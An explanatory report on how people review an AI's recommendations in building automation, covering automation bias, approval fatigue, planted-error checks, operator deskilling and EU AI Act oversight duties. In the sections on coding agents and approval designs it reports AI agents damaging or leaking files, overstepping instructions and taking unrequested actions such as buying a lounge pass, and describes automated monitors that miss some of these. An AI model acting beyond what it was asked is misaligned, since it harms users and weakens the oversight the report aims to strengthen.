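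The benefit of automated advice depends on the recipient's experience. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but didn't help specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the gain. In a building, an agent's diagnosis of a faulty chiller might help a new technician a lot but be of no use to a chiller specialist.

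A well-tested AI may already choose routine setpoints better than the operator does, and an operator who overrides it without extra information will often make the result worse.

False alarms are a common reason people ignore software, and they are hard to avoid when real faults are rare. Suppose software checks 1,000 pieces of equipment a day, of which 5 have a real fault. It detects all 5 but also flags 5 percent of the healthy equipment, which produces about 50 false alarms. About 91 percent of its alarms are therefore false. An operator who dismisses every alarm will be right about nine times out of ten but will miss all 5 real faults.

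### What review does to 1,000 recommendations

A more suspicious reviewer catches more bad recommendations but also refuses more good ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A reviewer catches 60 percent of the wrong ones and mistakenly refuses 5 percent of the good ones.

The reviewer stops 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations and lets 20 through, but also stops 5 percent of the 950 good ones, or about 48. That makes about 68 mistakes in total, compared with 50 without any review.

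Review can still be worthwhile because the two mistakes rarely do equal harm. Refusing a good setpoint change wastes a little energy, while accepting a bad one might spoil a room full of stored paper. The reviewer prevented 30 wrong acceptances but caused 47.5 wrong refusals, so review is worthwhile if a wrong acceptance does more than 47.5 ÷ 30, or about 1.6, times as much harm as a wrong refusal. This calculation leaves out the reviewer's time, which the cost rule for preset limits includes.

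The result changes with the reviewer and with the AI:

| | Original case | Less alert reviewer | Better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations, of 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Share of them caught | 60% | 35% | 60% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 20 | 32.5 | 4 |
| Good recommendations refused | 47.5 | 47.5 | 49.5 |
| **Total mistakes with review** | **67.5** | **80** | **53.5** |
| Total mistakes without review | 50 | 50 | 10 |
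| Review pays if a wrong acceptance costs more than | 1.6 wrong refusals | 2.7 wrong refusals | 8.3 wrong refusals |

The 35 percent in the middle column is the rate at which Skitka's students resisted wrong instructions. In the last column, the AI improves but the reviewer's habits stay the same, and review multiplies the number of mistakes by more than five. Review then makes sense only for actions where accepting a wrong recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a correct one, such as restarting a damaged chiller.

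The last column probably overstates how well the reviewer does, because people tend to check a reliable aid less. Goddard's thesis cites several studies in which people became complacent with automation that was highly but not perfectly reliable. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) raises the same problem for prescribing software: its rare errors become harder to catch as it gets more accurate. If the reviewer of the better AI caught only 35 percent of its errors, a wrong acceptance would have to do about 14 times as much harm as a wrong refusal.

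Two reviewers can have the same rejection rate but catch very different numbers of wrong recommendations. The reviewer in the original case rejects about 78 of 1,000 recommendations, including 30 of the 50 wrong ones. Someone who rejected 78 at random would catch only about 4 of those 50.

The table does not include omission errors. If the AI also overlooked ten failing pumps that month, the reviewer received no recommendation about them.

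### From cockpits and clinics to control rooms

People in building trials have been able to catch an AI's mistakes, but the trials don't show how often they do. Operators checked every setting in the Yokohama office, but the researchers didn't report how many settings the operators changed. When Pritoni and colleagues tested fault correction, every correction sent for approval was right, so there were no wrong ones to catch. Any estimate of how often building operators catch mistakes therefore has to come from other work.

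Industrial control rooms are a closer match to building automation than cockpits are. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) simulated the control room of a formaldehyde plant and gave four groups of 23 people different kinds of support, including an AI decision aid for one group. Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, and the average age was 25, so they don't represent people who have run a plant for years. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared an ordinary dashboard with a language-model assistant for industrial decisions. It measured how willing people said they would be to rely on the system in future, which is a poor guide to whether they would catch its errors.

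Building operators may do better than the participants in many experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. Where experts did tasks from their own jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. Operators have a reason to read each request because they have to deal with the complaints if a floor gets too hot. But the radiologists and the doctors in Pakistan were also experts doing familiar work, and wrong advice misled many of them.

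Buildings respond slowly, which should help operators notice a wrong recommendation. A gauge in Skitka's simulator stayed in the red for only ten seconds, while a building operator can usually take ten minutes to consider a supply-air setpoint and check the humidity first. But operators may not use that time, and the slow response removes the urgency that might prompt them to check.

Feedback is much weaker in a building, which probably makes things worse. If the operator wrongly approves 15 °C, the complaint about a clammy room may come hours later, go to someone else, or never come. If they wrongly refuse it, the wasted energy is hidden in the monthly bill. An operator could repeat either mistake for a year without finding out, so years of experience may teach them less about the AI's errors than the radiologists' results suggest.

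The errors in the medical experiments were also unusually frequent. Three of the six cases in the Pakistan trial contained an error, as did 12 of the last 40 mammograms. If only 1 setpoint proposal in 50 is wrong, operators will have less reason to stay suspicious and may catch a smaller share of the errors.

The number of buildings per operator may matter most. An operator on site with a single building can walk upstairs and feel whether the air is damp. One who supervises forty buildings from a regional centre has other alarms to deal with and may never have seen the room. The remote operator's situation is close to that of the students with the joystick, who missed 41 percent of the events their aid didn't announce and followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions. Those figures shouldn't be treated as forecasts for a building, but an owner who plans to have one person approve proposals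 for forty sites should assume that a large share of the wrong ones will get through, and limit the AI's authority to what the buildings can tolerate if that happens.

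## What keeps reviewers careful when there are many actions to approve?

Suppose a regional operator looks after thirty buildings, and the AI in each one sends ten approval requests a day, for a total of 300. An operator who did nothing else during an eight-hour shift would have 96 seconds for each request, and one who could spare only two hours would have 24 seconds. Checking the office's supply-air proposal properly, including the humidity and the airflow to the sunny rooms, might take five minutes, and 300 checks of that length would take 25 hours.

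Approval requests won't arrive evenly. If 100 of them come in the hour when the buildings start up, the operator has 36 seconds for each. Most will be sensible, so it is tempting to approve the next one without reading it. Nobody appears to have measured this approval fatigue among building operators. The closest evidence comes from people who approve the actions of coding agents, and from industrial control rooms with too many alarms.

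### Programmers and their prompts

Coding agents write software and run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans. A plan takes one decision for a whole piece of work, while a user may have to review hundreds of commands in a day.

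Anthropic also tested whether people were reading the prompts. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the prompts with an automated check, and the testers were not risking their own projects. The fall from 17 to 5 percent may also partly reflect who the testers were, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. But even 17 percent is low. If 6 of the regional operator's 300 daily requests were wrong, a 17 percent catch rate would stop about one a day, and a 5 percent rate about one every three days.

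People also change their habits as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new users, in about 9 percent of its steps compared with 5 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. This strategy can be sensible as long as people are actually watching the agent.

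Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of AI-written code over seven months. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, the share they approved rose from 28 to 42 percent, and they wrote 22 percent fewer comments per review. Approvals of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. But the AI's code may have improved, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of its quality. They favour habituation because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most, though reviewers who rightly trusted better code would also comment less.

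Some users stop reviewing altogether. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged or leaked files, or had a flaw that could let this happen. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions ran with automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. People are more likely to report failures than normal use, so these counts don't measure how often approval fails.

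In a survey of programmers reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 48 percent of 107 respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests," one interviewee said. But 77 percent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so people seem to concentrate on requests that look risky. In a building, the risky requests may not stand out, because a 2-degree change looks the same on the screen whether it affects an office or an operating theatre.

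### Too many alarms

Industrial plants had a similar problem with alarms decades ago. In 1998, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. According to HPOG, an oil and gas industry group, investigators found that the plant's operators routinely ignored alarms, of which there were 300 to 400 a day. The regional operator's 300 requests would be a similar load.

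Marking important alarms helps only if few alarms are marked. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021) reports that 275 alarms were active in the 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and that 87 percent of them had high priority. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, recommends giving high priority to only 5 percent of alarms. For the regional operator, that would be 15 requests a day.

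EEMUA also recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. That allows 48 in an eight-hour shift. People may be able to handle more for short periods. Louisiana State University tested more than 30 students on a pipeline simulator, according to Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*. Their performance stayed flat from one to ten alarms per ten minutes, according to Control Design's *The Keys to Operator Performance*. It fell severely at twenty per ten minutes, according to Uhack's *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2010). The version published in 2015 under the same title recommends at most one alarm a minute, with alarms grouped by category instead of listed by time.

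The regional operator's average of about six requests every ten minutes is below that limit, but the 17 in the start-up hour are well above it. The operator would probably cope less well than the students did at the same rate, because the students had learned how to respond to each alarm, whereas an approver has to judge whether a proposal is right.

*Why is alarm management an issue?*, from the UK's safety regulator, the HSE, says that every alarm should be useful to the operator and have a defined response. The same rule would suit approval requests. If operators have never refused a certain kind of request, an owner could consider whether preset limits could replace it. But operators may have approved those requests without reading them, so someone should examine a sample first.

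### Deciding before the advice appears

One way to make people think is to hold back the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with 199 people in their 2021 paper *To Trust or to Think*. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace a high-carbohydrate ingredient with a similar one lower in carbohydrates. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

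With these designs, people followed wrong suggestions less often than when they were shown the suggestion and an explanation at once, but they still followed some. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work, and an owner can't assume that every operator will enjoy it at the end of a shift.

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice can also make people too reluctant to change their minds. In *Who Goes First?*, a 2022 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. They also found its advice less useful. The extra step did not slow them down overall.

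It makes sense for the regional operator to decide a few important requests before seeing the AI's recommendation. For a chiller restart, the operator could check the readings and record whether to restart the chiller before the recommendation appears. They could do the same for ten randomly chosen routine requests a day, which would take 50 minutes at five minutes each. An operator with 24 seconds per request can't do this for all 300 and, if required to, would soon learn to enter any plausible answer to make the recommendation appear.

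### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

Explanations often make people more likely to agree with an AI without making them check its recommendations more. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

Vasconcelos and colleagues got a better result in 2023, in five experiments where 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations that made a hard maze much easier to check reduced people's reliance on the AI's wrong answers. This suggests judging the reason line in an approval request by how much easier it makes the proposal to check. For example, "Outdoor dew point 16 °C, limit 14 °C" lets the operator spot a bad proposal in seconds, while "Several boxes are reheating cooled air" just gives them a reason to agree.

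Showing the AI's uncertainty has helped in some experiments. In a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with an AI's help. When the AI's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more answers right. Accuracy information also helped the doctors who used ChatGPT-5.1 in the trial of behavioural nudges. However, in a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's reliability but didn't improve the decisions they made with its help.

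A confidence score is easy to display and helps a busy operator choose which proposals to read first. But the operator may then stop reading the others, including those where the AI is confident but wrong.

### Asking about fewer actions

Asking reviewers to approve fewer actions leaves more time for each, but some of the actions that no longer need approval will be wrong. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this trade-off with 125 coding actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by 2 percentage points with each request, until it reaches 20 percent. The share of dangerous actions that got through was 57 percent when the software asked about every action and 42 percent when it asked about 64 percent of all actions.

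No people took part, and the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. But the model is useful for seeing what a smaller number of requests has to achieve. Apply it to the regional operator, again with 6 wrong requests a day spread evenly among the 300:

| | Review all 300 | Review 50 chosen by software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong requests that reach the operator | 6 | 4 |
| Average chance of catching one | 32% | 87% |
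| **Wrong requests stopped** | **1.9** | **3.5** |

The smaller pile is better here even though it leaves out two of the six wrong requests. It would stop being better if the software's choice included fewer than about 2.2 of the six on average, and fifty requests picked at random would include only one on average. The benefit therefore depends on how well the software chooses, and the owner can find that out only by also checking some of the requests it didn't choose.

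People don't necessarily review approval requests more carefully when there are fewer of them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three approval designs in a study of 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

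| Design | People | Average requests | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 34 | 18 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| AI model chooses which actions need approval | 44 | 10 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Person writes four rules beforehand | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The AI model in the second row sent all seven unrequested actions to the person, so it could not have done better at picking them out. People still approved nearly half of them. The session was probably too short to cause much fatigue, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether fewer requests would help someone facing 300.

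Software can also take over the routine checks. In the experiment where testers refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent. But it missed 17 percent in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

Buyers may have trouble seeing how an automatic reviewer approves or blocks actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer with little transparency. For a building, written limits on automated actions are easier to inspect, but they don't show whether an unusual action makes sense.

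Combining many small approvals into one review can also save reviewers' attention. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts or rejects them together. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. Building operators could review a week of proposed schedule changes this way, but not urgent actions such as moving a cooling valve immediately.

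### Rules written in advance

Rules look bad in the last row of Yan's table because the people in that group used them to settle little in advance. Before the simulated day began, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the decisions came back as requests during the day.

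People who had written rules then approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions that came back to them (133 of 199), compared with 40 percent in the group that was asked to approve every action. Only 15 unrequested actions went ahead because of an "allow" rule. Yan's data don't show why the people who wrote rules were more permissive later, but some may have felt that the rules had already dealt with the risk.

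The comparison is weakened by two things: Yan added more people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, and the rules were very broad. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between the rules group and the group that approved every action remained statistically reliable, but the difference between the rules group and the group that received AI-chosen requests did not. People in all three groups reported similarly high control, so an owner shouldn't judge a set of rules by how comfortable operators feel with it.

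A numerical limit such as 12 to 18 °C avoids this problem because it determines which settings are allowed without asking anyone. But an owner filling in a permissions form should probably be wary of the middle option, "ask". Choosing it for every kind of action in thirty buildings would recreate the 300 requests. A better form would show how many requests each choice is likely to produce, as Yan also suggests.

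### Planted mistakes

Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and measure how many they catch. Rare targets are easy to miss. In a 2005 laboratory study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching pictures missed 7 percent of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. Planting mistakes among the actions awaiting approval makes errors less rare for reviewers.

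Some evidence also comes from a simulated process plant, which is closer to building work. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained people to use fault-diagnosis software. Those who saw it make a few wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, although not completely. The experiment had only 24 participants and tested failures during training, so it doesn't show whether planted mistakes keep an operator alert for years.

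The regional operator's software could plant three wrong requests a day, or 60 in 20 shifts. If the operator refused 36 of them, the true catch rate would probably be between 47 and 71 percent. That estimate is rough, but most owners have none. The planted requests need to resemble real errors, such as a 15 °C setpoint on a humid day, because anyone would refuse an obvious error such as 40 °C.

The software must never carry out a planted test action, even if the operator approves it. The owner should also tell operators about the tests beforehand and avoid punishing misses, or they may protect themselves by refusing anything slightly unusual.

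The approval log is an easier place to find warning signs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when proposals become more complex. These signs can appear before anything breaks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that reviewers can be overloaded long before a specific failure gets past them.

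A building's log should record how long each request was open on the operator's screen, because the time between submission and review also includes waiting in a queue. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, even as reviewers wrote fewer comments. Most of that time was probably spent in the queue.

### A second reviewer

The same plausible reason or false sensor reading can mislead two reviewers at once. If each catches 60 percent of wrong requests, together they catch 84 percent only if their mistakes are unrelated. In a flight-simulation study from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews followed wrong instructions and missed unannounced problems as often as people working alone.

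Sharing the review can also make each reviewer less careful. In a 2018 experiment, Cymek found that people checked automation less when a partner was monitoring it too. An owner can reduce this effect by hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second and recording each answer separately.

Reviewing every request twice would turn the regional operator's 300 reviews into 600, so a second review makes sense only for a few actions, such as restarting a damaged chiller. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that reviewers not benefit from approving the AI's output. A manager whose bonus depends on energy savings, for example, would be a poor second reviewer for a proposal to turn off cooling.

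### Does the operator forget how to run the building?

Even a careful reviewer needs to know what a good decision looks like. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that operators gradually lose that knowledge as their work is automated. Designers automate the tasks they know how to and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the automation can't handle a situation. These situations are often the hardest, and the operator faces them with little recent practice.

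Bainbridge described several ways operators lose ability when they stop running a plant by hand. Their physical control skills fade, and they become slower to recall the right knowledge, because people remember best what they use often. An operator who has only been watching also has to work out the plant's current state and where it is heading before acting, which someone running it by hand would already know. The next generation of operators is worse off, because they may never have run the plant by hand.

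The final irony in Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is that the most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice. If an office's AI failed on the hottest afternoon of the summer, the operator would have to decide how many chillers to run and how cold the air should be.

Recent evidence from medicine supports the concern. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in Poland before and after doctors there began using AI to help find growths. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and the doctors' total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so a heavier workload may explain part of the drop.

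People may also fail to gain skills in the first place. In a randomised trial that Anthropic published in January 2026, 52 mostly junior programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others. Participants who asked the AI to explain things did better than those who only had it write the code. A new building operator who only approves setpoints may also learn less.

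Skills don't all fade at the same rate. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft and read its instruments fairly well, even with little recent practice. They had more trouble keeping track of their position, working out the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures. Pilots who let their minds wander while the automation flew did worse on these tasks than those who kept following the flight.

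This suggests that a building operator will easily remember how to type a setpoint or open a valve, but will find it harder to retain the skill of deciding what to do when the air is damp, two chillers are running and a third has just failed. Watching the AI attentively may preserve some of that skill, but an operator with 300 requests to clear has little time to follow any one building.

### Planned days without the AI

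Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly during each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. Manual practice may also improve monitoring. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people detected more of the automation's failures after briefly doing its task themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends rotating people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task.

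The office could have one manual day a month, on which the operator chooses the setpoints and sees the AI's proposals only afterwards. If the AI normally cuts the cooling bill by 10 percent and the operator saves nothing, one manual day in 21 working days reduces the saving to about 9.5 percent. The regional operator could take over one building a week and cover all thirty in about seven months. Preset limits and equipment protections should stay on throughout.

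Comparing the operator's choices with the AI's proposals afterwards would make the practice more useful, because the operator otherwise gets little feedback. The comparison would also show whether the operator can still find a reasonable setpoint without help. The owner should include some hot and humid days once the operator has managed the mild ones.

Operators need to practise for rare failures in a simulator or on paper, because nobody should switch off a chiller in a heatwave for practice. The exercise should use real readings from a past incident and set a time limit for deciding what to do.

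## Who is responsible for an approved action, and what does the law require?

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, and most software that adjusts a building's heating and cooling falls outside that class. Contracts and ordinary liability law usually matter more for an approved setpoint change. The Act is still a useful place to start because it sets out what a person needs to oversee an AI system and covers some fire alarms and lifts.

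### What does Article 14 ask for?

Article 14 is the Act's rule on human oversight. Suppliers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and its setting. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page then lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples here apply them to an AI that controls a data centre's fire alarms:

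| Clause of Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults | Know which kinds of fire it may miss |
| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Remember that a silent panel doesn't prove there is no fire |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Tell a fire warning from a sensor fault |
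| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Sound the alarm when the AI hasn't |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | Hand control to conventional detectors |

In a building, the "safe state" in the last clause depends on the system being stopped. Switching off a fire alarm leaves people unprotected, so its stop button has to start some other form of protection. A lift should stop at a floor and open its doors.

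The word "reverse" in clause (d) applies to the system's output, not to effects the output has already had.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. An AI that acts within preset limits could comply if the overseer can follow what it is doing and step in. The exception is remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. If a lobby camera with this software identifies a banned visitor, staff may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not cover a face reader that only checks whether someone is the badge holder they claim to be.

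Clause (b) is the weakest of the five. It requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but Skitka's students followed wrong instructions even though they knew the aid could fail. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that the Act uses the term to mean overtrust in AI outputs, so the clause doesn't address operators who reject good advice. A supplier might try to satisfy it with a warning in the manual. The broader duty to make oversight effective should require more, such as a test with planted errors, but the Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

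Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details. A supplier that follows an official EU standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have published only one of these standards, on quality management. The rest are still in development, so suppliers have no official standard for oversight.

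### What the supplier owes and what the owner owes

The Act divides duties between a "provider", which develops the system and puts it on the market, and a "deployer", which uses it. In a building, the provider is usually the software supplier and the deployer is the owner or a facilities company. The operator who clicks "approve" is normally neither, so the Act's oversight duties fall on the operator's employer.

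The provider must build in oversight measures where technically feasible, and identify any others the deployer should put in place. For example, the provider might build in an override and specify that a trained person must be on shift to use it.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the system appears to present a risk, the deployer must suspend its use and tell the provider. An owner who puts one operator in charge of thirty high-risk systems could break these rules even if the supplier's interface is excellent.

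The owner can also become a provider by changing a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, for instance by letting a data centre's cooling optimiser control its fire alarms. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, then requires the original supplier to hand over technical documents, explain known failures and give access for testing. The supplier owes none of this if it clearly specified that the system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. Suppliers have good reason to include that statement in their manuals, so owners should check for it before connecting anything new.

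### Which building systems are high-risk?

A system can become high-risk by one of two routes. The first is a list of uses, which includes safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this entry narrowly. The system must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, and its user must be an organisation that a member state has designated as critical. "Heating" means district heating or cooling, which serves many buildings from a central plant, so an office's own boiler doesn't count.

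A supplier may not know which of its customers are on the critical list, because that status can be confidential. Under the Commission's solution, a critical customer can demand a compliant system in its contract without revealing why.

The second route is through product law. The AI must be a product covered by certain EU laws, such as those on lifts and gas appliances, or a safety component of one. The product must also need an assessment by an independent body.

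A system can be a safety component because its purpose is to reduce danger or because its failure would create danger. The European Commission's draft gives two examples from home heating. An AI that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. An AI that only schedules the heating is not, because its failure would only lead to a cold room or a higher bill.

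The July amendment added much of this distinction to the Act. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, automation or convenience is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The "unless" condition doesn't mention property, although the general definition of a safety component does. An energy optimiser whose failure could only freeze a coil and flood an empty floor therefore seems to fall outside the high-risk class, even if the flood causes expensive damage.

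Fans, chillers and powered gates are generally machinery, which the amendment treats separately. The Commission must add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules, and these must apply by August 2028.

### Three systems put to the test

| System | High-risk? | Why | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office comfort optimiser | No | Its failure causes discomfort or wastes energy | – |
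| Fire-alarm controller in a critical operator's data centre | Yes | It directly protects people and the site | 2 December 2027 |
| Lift controller that manages the doors | Yes | Its failure could injure someone | 2 August 2028 |

Article 14 does not require an override for the office comfort optimiser, the AI that raises the supply air from 13 to 15 °C. Its supplier and the building's owner must still support their staff's understanding of AI, because that duty covers all AI systems. The owner can use Article 14's five clauses as a purchasing checklist.

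The AI's risk class could change if the same supplier extends its software to the burners in the office's gas boiler. The supplier would then have to consider what happens when the software fails. A separate, conventional device that shuts off the gas may keep the AI out of the high-risk class. This gives suppliers a good incentive to keep basic protections independent of the AI.

The EU AI Act's introduction mentions fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres, and the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists it as high-risk. A fire-alarm controller in an ordinary office or hotel appears not to be high-risk, because neither building is on the list of critical infrastructure and the EU's law on construction products, which covers fire alarms, is not among the product laws that can make an AI system high-risk. People in those buildings have to rely on fire law instead.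 This is a strange result, since people asleep in a hotel need a working alarm at least as much as data-centre staff do.

AI that controls a data centre's cooling would probably not be high-risk, because the Commission's draft excludes systems that optimise performance and cost. A cooling failure like the one that halted trading at CME can cause very large financial losses without endangering anyone.

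According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, an AI that manages a lift's door timing and detects obstacles is a safety component even if its supplier only meant to make the lift more efficient. Lifts also need an independent assessment, so the AI meets the second condition for being high-risk. Software that only decides which lift answers a call shouldn't count as high-risk if it can't affect the doors or brakes and its failure would only mean a longer wait.

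The Act's list of high-risk uses also covers AI that allocates work based on people's behaviour or personal traits, which a building manager might overlook. An agent that sends repair jobs to whichever technician is free probably isn't high-risk, but one that chooses technicians by how quickly they worked last month may be, even if it never controls any equipment.

### Can an approval gate change the classification?

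Adding a person to approve an AI system's decisions doesn't exempt the supplier from the high-risk rules, because the European Commission treats human oversight as a duty that follows from the high-risk classification. A system that does purely preparatory work can be exempt, but one that recommends a specific action in a specific case doesn't qualify for this exemption.

The Commission's examples are less consistent. An AI that warns electricity grid operators of a coming outage is not high-risk, partly because it only adds to the operators' options. Yet a translation tool for transport staff is high-risk because clear communication contributes to safety. A supplier of fault-detection software for a district cooling plant could cite these examples to argue that its product is high-risk or that it is not.

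The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) don't bind anyone. Their chapter on general principles states that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft also dates from May 2026, two months before the amendment changed the definition of a safety component.

### Old systems get more time

The July amendment postponed the start dates to the two shown in the table because the standards and national authorities weren't ready. High-risk infrastructure systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Public authorities must still make their existing systems comply by 2 August 2030.

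The exemption covers a whole product model, not just the units already installed. If a supplier first sells a fire-alarm controller model in November 2027, it can keep selling identical units in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. A data centre that wants Article 14's protections should therefore ask for them in the contract instead of relying on the purchase date. AI suppliers also update their products often, and any update could end the exemption if the change is significant enough.

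### Government advice on AI in control systems

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States and Australia, with seven partner organisations including agencies in Britain, Canada and Germany, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* for operators of critical infrastructure. The guidance has no legal force of its own, but it suits building automation, which is a form of operational technology.

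The agencies want people to remain responsible for safety, and they advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. They also ask for a fallback that keeps the plant running safely when the AI fails or someone disconnects it. They advise operators to test an AI system away from live equipment first and to include AI failures in their emergency plans. For the office, that means trying the agent on a simulated air handler, then checking that the conventional control sequence takes over when someone disconnects the agent.

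Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, is voluntary and covers AI agents in general. It recommends that organisations decide in advance which steps, such as irreversible actions, need a person's approval, and check that this approval still works in practice. The second recommendation goes further than Article 14's clause on awareness.

After an accident, a court may consider voluntary guidance when deciding what a careful owner would have done. A buyer can also make the guidance binding by writing it into a contract.

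### Who may command fire equipment?

Fire codes are much more specific than AI law about whose command takes priority. The International Building Code is a model code that becomes law where a US state or city adopts it, often with changes. It gives on-off and open-close commands from the firefighters' smoke-control panel the highest priority in the building. Other control points, automatic or manual, may act on a piece of equipment only while its switch on that panel is set to "auto".

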